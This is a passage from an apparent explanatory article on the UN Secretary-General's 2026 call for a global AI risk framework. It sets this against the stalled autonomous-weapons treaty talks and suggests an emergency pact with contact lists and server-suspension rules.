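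On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He wants independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants comparable assessments and common terms, which a pact would also need, rather than identical rules everywhere. Gill has said the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

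A large majority may not be enough to produce a treaty either. At the General Assembly in October, 163 states voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons and only five voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The Geneva talks then continued without producing a treaty and were extended to 2028. An emergency pact threatens armies less, so it may do better, especially if it excludes military systems. If governments spend the year Guterres has proposed on a contact list, a standard form for warnings and draft rules for suspending a server, they will at least have a text to work from when an emergency makes them willing to sign.
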